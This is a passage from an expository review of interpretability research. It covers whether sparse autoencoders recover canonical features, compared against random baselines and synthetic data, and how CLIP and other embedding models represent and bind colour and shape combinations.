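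The version that stays near its random start can still learn a fair amount. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point. Training also adjusts the encoder, which determines when each latent fires. Good scores for this version therefore show that a latent can score well without pointing closely along any true feature, but not that random directions are as useful as learned ones.

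With three training runs for each version, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. Training therefore helps, but often less than one would expect if these scores measured the recovery of true features. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Random directions could score well even if the language model has a canonical set and SAEs find it, so the baselines don't rule this out.

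Agreement between seeds is a harder test for such baselines. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so two dictionaries of fixed random directions would share almost no directions. Even if two latents kept near different random starts both moved as far as allowed towards the same feature, their similarity would typically be only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Agreement also shows whether the language model has learned anything. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had explanations that scored well.

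The baselines also suggest that dictionaries from different seeds may differ because some decoder directions stay close to their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues observed that one SAE reached most of its final accuracy after 5 per cent of its training, while most of its decoder directions were still close to those values. The GPT-2 latents that reappear in nearly every run must have moved a long way. But in very large dictionaries, where Paulo and Belrose found less overlap, more of the latents might stay close to where they started.

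### Tests with known features

Synthetic data can help separate the explanations, because it is built from a true set of features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so it had the right size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, though they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a similarity above 0.8.

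The TopK SAE found the features, so the data contained enough information to find them, and the other three SAEs must have failed because of their objectives or their training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that strictly limiting the number of active latents on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. One could test whether the objective or the training is the cause by starting an SAE at the true dictionary and seeing whether it stays there. In *Sparse but Wrong*, an SAE moved away from the correct features when its L0 was too low, so the objective was the cause in that case.

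The results were worse when some features were much more common than others, as in real text. The TopK SAE then recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the most common ones. All four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK's advantage may not extend to language models, since restricted versions of a TopK SAE also scored close to the fully trained one on Gemma 2 2B.

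Rankings of SAEs on synthetic data also vary between studies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the features in SynthSAEBench best. When Korznikov and colleagues tested their own SAEs on it, Matryoshka came last and TopK first. They used different training settings and measured the similarity of directions, whereas the original ranking used F1 scores, which depend on when latents fire. A poor result for one type of SAE may therefore reflect the training settings or the metric, so it is weak evidence about whether SAEs in general can find a canonical set.

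SAEs can also disagree when they do find the true features. In one experiment in *Position*, the data had 80 features and each SAE had 160 latents. The true features had an average similarity of 0.95 with their matching latents, but two dictionaries had an average similarity of only 0.77 with each other. With more latents than features, several latents can represent the same feature about equally well, and different runs learn different ones. If real SAEs have spare latents, they could disagree about many latents and still contain nearly all of a canonical set. With 800 features and only 80 latents, the averages were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60 respectively. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so it is unclear which case is closer to real SAEs.

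High agreement also doesn't guarantee correct features. In a smaller test with 16 features and 16 latents, TopK SAEs had a similarity of 0.97 with the true features, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty. But on GPT-2, the L1 SAEs were the most stable.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dataset in which some of the true features are hard to identify. It had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with eight active at a time. Eighty of the features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 unrelated features reappeared in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently in each run. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails and the data need not determine a unique dictionary.

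Something similar may happen in GPT-2. The unstable latents of different SAEs tended to lie in the same subspace, though their individual directions differed. But this subspace was much larger than a plane. Its effective dimension was about 60 per cent of the layer's 768 dimensions, so even a random direction would lie largely within it. Gerasimov and colleagues regard the synthetic data as evidence for one possible cause of instability, not as proof that it explains every unstable latent.

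The synthetic plane had 20 true directions because the researchers chose them. Dictionaries trained on a continuous range of hues would disagree in much the same way, even though there would be no particular 20 directions to find. For unstable latents of this kind, comparing more dictionaries can't show whether SAEs are missing a canonical set or no such set exists.

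## What networks themselves do with colours and shapes

SAE dictionaries can disagree because of how researchers train them, so they are indirect evidence of how a network encodes information. Researchers can study the encoding more directly by choosing properties such as colour and shape in advance, showing a trained network many combinations of them, and measuring how its activations and answers change.

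Many of these experiments use CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a single vector, called an *embedding*, and training gives images and their captions similar embeddings. To label an image, CLIP compares the image's embedding with those of several candidate captions and chooses the closest.

### Adding up the parts

In a factored code, the embedding of "a red car" would be the sum of a vector for red and a vector for car. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) looked for such sums in CLIP's text encoder. Exact sums would determine only the differences between colours, so they defined the vector for red as the average embedding of all phrases containing "red", minus the average of all the embeddings. They call these vectors "ideal words" because they differ from the embeddings of the words themselves.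 In plots of phrases such as "a photo of a red car", the points formed shapes with roughly parallel edges, as the additivity test requires.

They also used the sums to label photographs. Each image in the MIT-States collection is labelled with an attribute and an object, and there are 28,175 possible pairs. CLIP chose the right pair for 7.7 per cent of the images when it compared each image with the embeddings of all the pairs, and for 11.5 per cent when it used sums of ideal words, which need only 360 vectors. On UT-Zappos, a similar collection, the sums did slightly worse than the full pairs, at 10.8 per cent against 12.4. The sums therefore lose little of the information needed for this task, although CLIP seldom finds the right pair with either method.

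In the phrase "green house", the word "house" changes the meaning of "green". The ordinary embedding reflects this change, but the sum of the ideal words for "green" and "house" leaves it out. When Trager and colleagues gave that sum to the image generator Stable Diffusion, it drew houses that were green in colour. Replacing the vector for green with one for another colour changed the colour of the house, and the same colour vectors also worked for a bike. The evidence is a few example pictures, not a measurement, but it suggests that the original embedding contained both the sum and something specific to the combination.

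High accuracy at predicting combinations from separate colour and shape scores doesn't show which of the two codes a network uses. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) used a linear model to predict which images contained a combination, such as a red sphere, from CLIP's scores for "red" and "sphere". Each score came from the average embedding of the images with that property. The model's mean average precision reached 0.971, where 1 is a perfect ranking. But suppose each of nine coloured shapes had its own direction at right angles to the others. A red sphere would then score one third on the average for red and one third on the average for spheres. A red cube would score one third for red and zero for spheres, so adding the two scores would still pick out red spheres.

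In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) measured how much of the variation in image embeddings such sums explain. They tested networks from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on computer-generated images, and counted only variation relevant to the labelled properties. The sums explained 40 to 60 per cent of it, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. Vectors for different properties were also nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Training moves these networks towards a factored code but leaves them well short of it. Much of the unexplained variation could come from combination features, or from noise.

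### Combinations left out of training

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers from scratch to test whether networks generalise to new combinations of properties, as a factored code predicts. Each classifier named two properties of an image, such as the colour and identity of a digit. With three values of each property, there are nine combinations. The researchers trained the classifiers on six, so that every value appeared in two, and tested them on the other three.

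The classifiers were nearly perfect on the combinations they had seen, but their accuracy at recognising digits dropped by around 78 per cent on unseen ones. In each set of images, though, accuracy on at least one property fell much less, and in one set accuracy on orientation fell by only 3 per cent. A single network can therefore generalise well for one property and badly for another.

More images of the same combinations helped little. When Uselis and colleagues used up to four times as many, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80 per cent on unseen combinations. But in this experiment each value appeared in only one combination during training, so the networks had no way to tell the two properties apart, however many images they saw. Experiments that added values or combinations did improve accuracy, and they are better evidence that variety matters.

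When training included less than about 10 per cent of the combinations, even a probe trained on all of them read the properties poorly from the classifiers' activations. At 25 to 75 per cent, probes could read both properties perfectly, but sums of parts fitted the activations imperfectly, and the classifiers got 60 to 80 per cent of unseen combinations right. Above 75 per cent, the sums explained over 80 per cent of the variance, and accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90 per cent for most sets of images. So a probe can read a property perfectly before the network has a factored code for it. These figures are somewhat favourable, because the researchers selected each classifier's best training stage by its accuracy on the test combinations.

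A linear classifier needs far fewer examples when the code is fully factored. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the activations are exact sums of suitably independent vectors, two combinations per value are enough for the classifier to label all the others correctly. As in the additivity test, the differences between known objects then predict the vectors of the missing ones.

They used this method on networks that other researchers had already trained. For each set of images, the best network identified at least one property of unseen combinations with over 90 per cent accuracy, but no network was perfect. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, did best on shape, size and orientation. How factored a code is therefore depends on the property as well as the network.

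Uselis and colleagues (2026) study what a network must be like if it generalises. Suppose researchers keep an image encoder fixed and train linear readouts for colour and shape on different subsets of the combinations. To generalise, the readouts must be right about every combination, and retraining them on another suitable subset must not change their confidence about any image. For properties with two values and standard training, Uselis and colleagues prove that the embeddings must be sums of one vector per property, and that the difference between the vectors for red and blue must be at right angles to the difference between those for square and circle.

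The proof uses the fact that such training tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. For readouts trained on different subsets to agree, every training example must lie exactly on the edge of the margin. Changing a square to a circle then leaves the colour score unchanged, which implies the additive structure. Requiring identical confidence is very strict, and the researchers call it an idealisation. In real networks they found a weaker pattern, in which networks with embeddings closer to sums were also more accurate on unseen combinations. This correlation doesn't establish that the sums caused the accuracy.

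Behaviour alone can mislead us about which features a network uses. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) describes an experiment in which diffusion models learned from simple synthetic data to draw images with given properties. The models first memorised their training examples, then learned to draw combinations further and further from them. The ability to draw new combinations appeared suddenly, which the paper attributes to the way the success rates of the separate skills multiply. For example, if a picture requires four skills that each succeed half the time, all four succeed in about 6 per cent of attempts. If each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all four succeed in about 66 per cent. A sudden improvement on new combinations therefore needn't mean that the network has switched from features for combinations to features for their components.

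### A red circle beside a blue square

All these tests concern one object at a time, where a factored code works well. With two objects it runs into the binding problem, as Thorpe's semi-local code did. Let r, b, c and s be the vectors for red, blue, circle and square. A plain factored code represents a red circle beside a blue square as

(r + c) + (b + s)

and a blue circle beside a red square as

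(b + c) + (r + s)

The two sums are the same, so no later layer can tell the scenes apart.

In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2024) found the corresponding failure in CLIP. The model could combine properties in images of one object, as in "red cube", but its performance dropped dramatically when it had to match properties to the right objects, as in "red cube and blue sphere".

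The additive structure of CLIP's text embeddings helps explain the failure. Suppose every caption's embedding is exactly a colour vector plus a shape vector, and CLIP scores a caption by its inner product with the image embedding. For an image of a red circle and a blue square, the scores of the true captions "red circle" and "blue square" then have the same sum as the scores of the false captions "blue circle" and "red square". The true captions therefore cannot both outscore the false ones, however good the image encoder is. Trager and colleagues prove a related result: under mild conditions, text embeddings are exact sums if and only if the properties are independent under the model, given the image. They are not independent in a picture of a red car beside a blue house, because "red" fits "car" but not "house".

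A bag-of-words model treats its input as an unordered set of concepts. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that CLIP does this when it compares images with text, but not within each encoder. A probe trained on image embeddings alone can often recover which colour belongs to which shape. The embeddings therefore contain information about pairings that CLIP does not use when it compares images with captions. This is an example of the difference between features of the activations and features of the model.

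### How a network could keep the pairs apart

In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas survey ways a network could represent such relations and consider what an SAE would find in each case.

A network can transform each object's vector according to its role. With two different matrices A and B, it can represent a first object x and a second object y as

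A x + B y

Each matrix acts as a slot for one object, even if the slots overlap in activation space. If A is applied to the first object and B to the second, a red circle followed by a blue square gives the sum A(r + c) + B(b + s). This differs from the sum for a blue circle followed by a red square by (A − B)(r − b), which is zero only if both matrices map r − b to the same vector. Transformer attention layers do something similar when they add transformed information from one token to another.

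An SAE trained on such sums would probably learn separate latents for red in the first slot and red in the second. Wattenberg and Viégas call these *echo features*. Three colours and three shapes in two slots would produce 12 latents instead of six, and a researcher might mistake the extra ones for feature splitting. Someone who knew the matrices could match each latent with its echo and recover the list of six.

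Echo features could also explain why the best direction for detecting a property is sometimes a poor one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to each token's vector. A probe for toxic language, trained on the harmless last word of each text, might find only the direction of the copy. But making the next word less toxic might also require changing the original direction, and by a different amount.

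Transformers can instead leave the properties on separate tokens and tag the ones that belong together. In "a red circle and a blue square", the tokens for "red" and "circle" would share one *identity vector*, and those for "blue" and "square" would share another. Feng and Steinhardt found evidence of such tags in language models. A tag can be almost any vector, as long as different objects have different ones, so it need not correspond to any property of the text. An SAE might therefore learn good latents for red, blue, circle and square and still miss how they pair up. Wattenberg and Viégas call information that the usual methods miss in this way "dark matter". A related mechanism stores the position of another token instead of a shared tag, like a pointer in a computer program.

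Multiplication is another possibility. Write red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1), and likewise circle as (1, 0) and square as (0, 1). Multiplying every entry of an object's colour vector by every entry of its shape vector gives a small table with one cell for each combination. Adding the tables for a red circle and a blue square gives

| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 |

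while the scene with the colours exchanged fills the other two cells. With n entries in each vector the table has n² cells, so a network would have to compress it to fit in one layer. An SAE would then face a direction for every pair. If m features can combine freely, there are m² such directions, many of which may be too rare for the SAE to learn. The dictionary would resemble a combined code even though the network had built each pair by a rule from m parts. Wattenberg and Viégas hope that researchers could recover the parts by factoring the combination latents, but they had no method for doing this.

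They describe the arguments in their 2024 survey as conjectural. At the time, a study of whether CLIP used this kind of multiplication had produced largely negative results. Later experiments have tested more directly what the embeddings of scenes contain.

### Exchanging and removing objects

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied embeddings of scenes with two objects. They estimated a vector for each object, such as a red cube, by averaging the embeddings of scenes that contain it, and added the vectors for the two objects. In one set of images, these sums explained 84 per cent of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings, while sums of separate colour and shape vectors explained 71 per cent. For the text encoder, the figures were 92 and 84 per cent. Separate colour and shape vectors therefore explain most of the variance, but vectors for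 whole objects explain some that they do not.

These figures come from averages that took an object's position in the scene into account. Including position raised the share of variance in the image embeddings that colour and shape vectors explained from 30 to 71 per cent. One would expect this increase if CLIP represented "red" differently in different places, as the slot model does. However, an untrained image encoder also showed a smaller increase, from 14 to 34 per cent, so the architecture may produce part of the effect.

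Next, the researchers edited scene embeddings to change one property of one object. To turn a red cube blue, for example, they subtracted the vector for a red cube and added the vector for a blue cube. On one set of CLIP image embeddings, the edited embeddings matched the intended scene in every retrieval test, and probes gave the right answer 98 per cent of the time. Object vectors taken from single-object images still gave 97 per cent in the retrieval test. The edit evidently leaves the rest of the scene intact, which a plain factored code also predicts.

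Removing components is a better way to tell the codes apart. If scene embeddings contained only colour and shape vectors, subtracting these would leave nothing from which a probe could recover an object. Uselis and colleagues subtracted them and trained new probes on what was left. The table shows these probes' accuracy for CLIP and for an untrained version of its image encoder.

| Encoder | Colours and shapes, before and after | Whole objects, before and after |
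|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text | 1.00 → 0.06 | 1.00 → 0.99 |
| CLIP, images | 0.94 → 0.05 | 0.96 → 0.85 |
| Untrained, images | 0.76 → 0.06 | 0.71 → 0.66 |

The probes could no longer recognise separate properties, but they could still recognise whole objects. CLIP's embeddings must therefore contain information specific to combinations, and a list of component features would be incomplete. But the untrained image encoder shows the same pattern, so the result is weak evidence that CLIP's image encoder learned this information for a purpose. The evidence is stronger for text, because object recognition in an untrained text encoder fell from 0.60 to 0.26.

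Binding needs such a remainder. If a scene's embedding is the sum of its objects' embeddings, swapping the colours of a circle and a square changes it by the amount the four coloured shapes fail the additivity test. Take the earlier coordinates for colour, shape and their product, with the product axis shortened to a height h. A red circle at (1, −1, −h) and a blue square at (−1, 1, −h) add up to (0, 0, −2h), while a blue circle and a red square add up to (0, 0, 2h). A perfectly factored code has h = 0 and can't distinguish the two scenes, but even a small h is enough if there is little noise. A network can therefore be factored enough to generalise to new objects and still have a combination-specific part that distinguishes the scenes.

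### Memorised pairs and multiplied pairs

The combination-specific part could come from a general rule, or the network could have learned it separately for each pair. To distinguish these possibilities, Uselis and colleagues trained a small network to predict CLIP's scene embeddings from a list of the objects' properties, then tested it on scenes made only of objects it had not seen. Once the training data included more than 30 per cent of the possible objects, probes could read colours and shapes from the predicted embeddings with over 80 per cent accuracy. For whole objects, accuracy with image encoders never exceeded 20 per cent. Two other prediction methods gave similar results.

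So CLIP seems to build the shared part of an object's representation from components, but the rest follows no rule that these methods could find, much as if each colour-shape pair had its own combination feature. This would also explain why images and captions fail to match, since the two encoders could represent red and square in matching ways but have unrelated remainders for "red square". There could still be a more complicated rule that these methods missed.

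Other networks do learn a rule. The researchers trained pairs of transformers from scratch on synthetic scenes and tested them on objects they had never seen. As in the binding problem, the networks had to prefer the objects in a scene to those formed by swapping their properties. With 400 possible objects, the networks became accurate once training included about half of the objects. With 2,500 or more, about 30 per cent was enough. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training grew from 30 to 40 per cent.

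In these networks, sums of separate property vectors predicted colours and shapes well but failed to identify objects. Predictions improved when the formula for an object also included a product:

u(red) + u(square) + v(red) × v(square)

Here u and v are learned vectors, multiplied entry by entry. A formula that multiplied the properties of both objects did even better. The product for a red square that never occurred in training comes from vectors the network learned from other red things and other squares. Across about 500 trained networks, the product formula best fitted those that handled new objects best. The same formula could hardly identify any objects from CLIP or DINOv2 embeddings.

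The product rule fits neither list of features neatly. It needs only component vectors, but it gives each combination a vector that isn't the sum of its parts. An ordinary SAE can only sum its latents' vectors, so it would need extra latents for individual combinations to reproduce these embeddings exactly. Those extra latents would describe the activations correctly but hide the rule that lets the network handle new objects.

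### Different codes in one network

Binding also varies within a network. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure binding in bits, as the information a representation gives about which objects are present. They can also subtract the information the representation gives about the properties alone. If a scene is equally likely to show a red circle with a blue square or a blue circle with a red square, the properties are the same either way, so listing them all leaves one bit of uncertainty. A representation that specifies which colour goes with which shape supplies that bit, but a plain sum supplies none of it.

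They applied this measure to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch with a token. Many also have a summary token for the whole image. In scenes with several objects, the summary token held less than half of the binding information, and a probe could read most of that only by using products of activations. The patch tokens together held almost all of the binding information. These figures depend on the probes, since a poor probe makes a representation seem to contain less than it does.

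The difference makes sense if the network relies largely on location to bind colours to shapes. A patch token that covers part of a red circle can carry "red" and "circle" as separate components, because the blue square is on other patches. The summary token has to describe all the objects in one vector, where separate components don't show which colour goes with which shape. An SAE trained on patch tokens might therefore find mostly components, while one trained on the summary token might also need latents for combinations. None of these studies trained both SAEs to test this.

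The evidence favours a mixture of the two codes over either one alone. CLIP's embeddings consist largely of components, with a smaller part specific to each object, and small transformers trained on enough combinations compute the object-specific part by multiplication. The mixture depends on the property, the training data and the place in the network. Language models can tag tokens with identity vectors instead, and the model Marks studied represented the product of two unrelated properties, though less prominently than the properties themselves. Most of these experiments used synthetic scenes, because no collection of natural photographs contains every combination the tests require.
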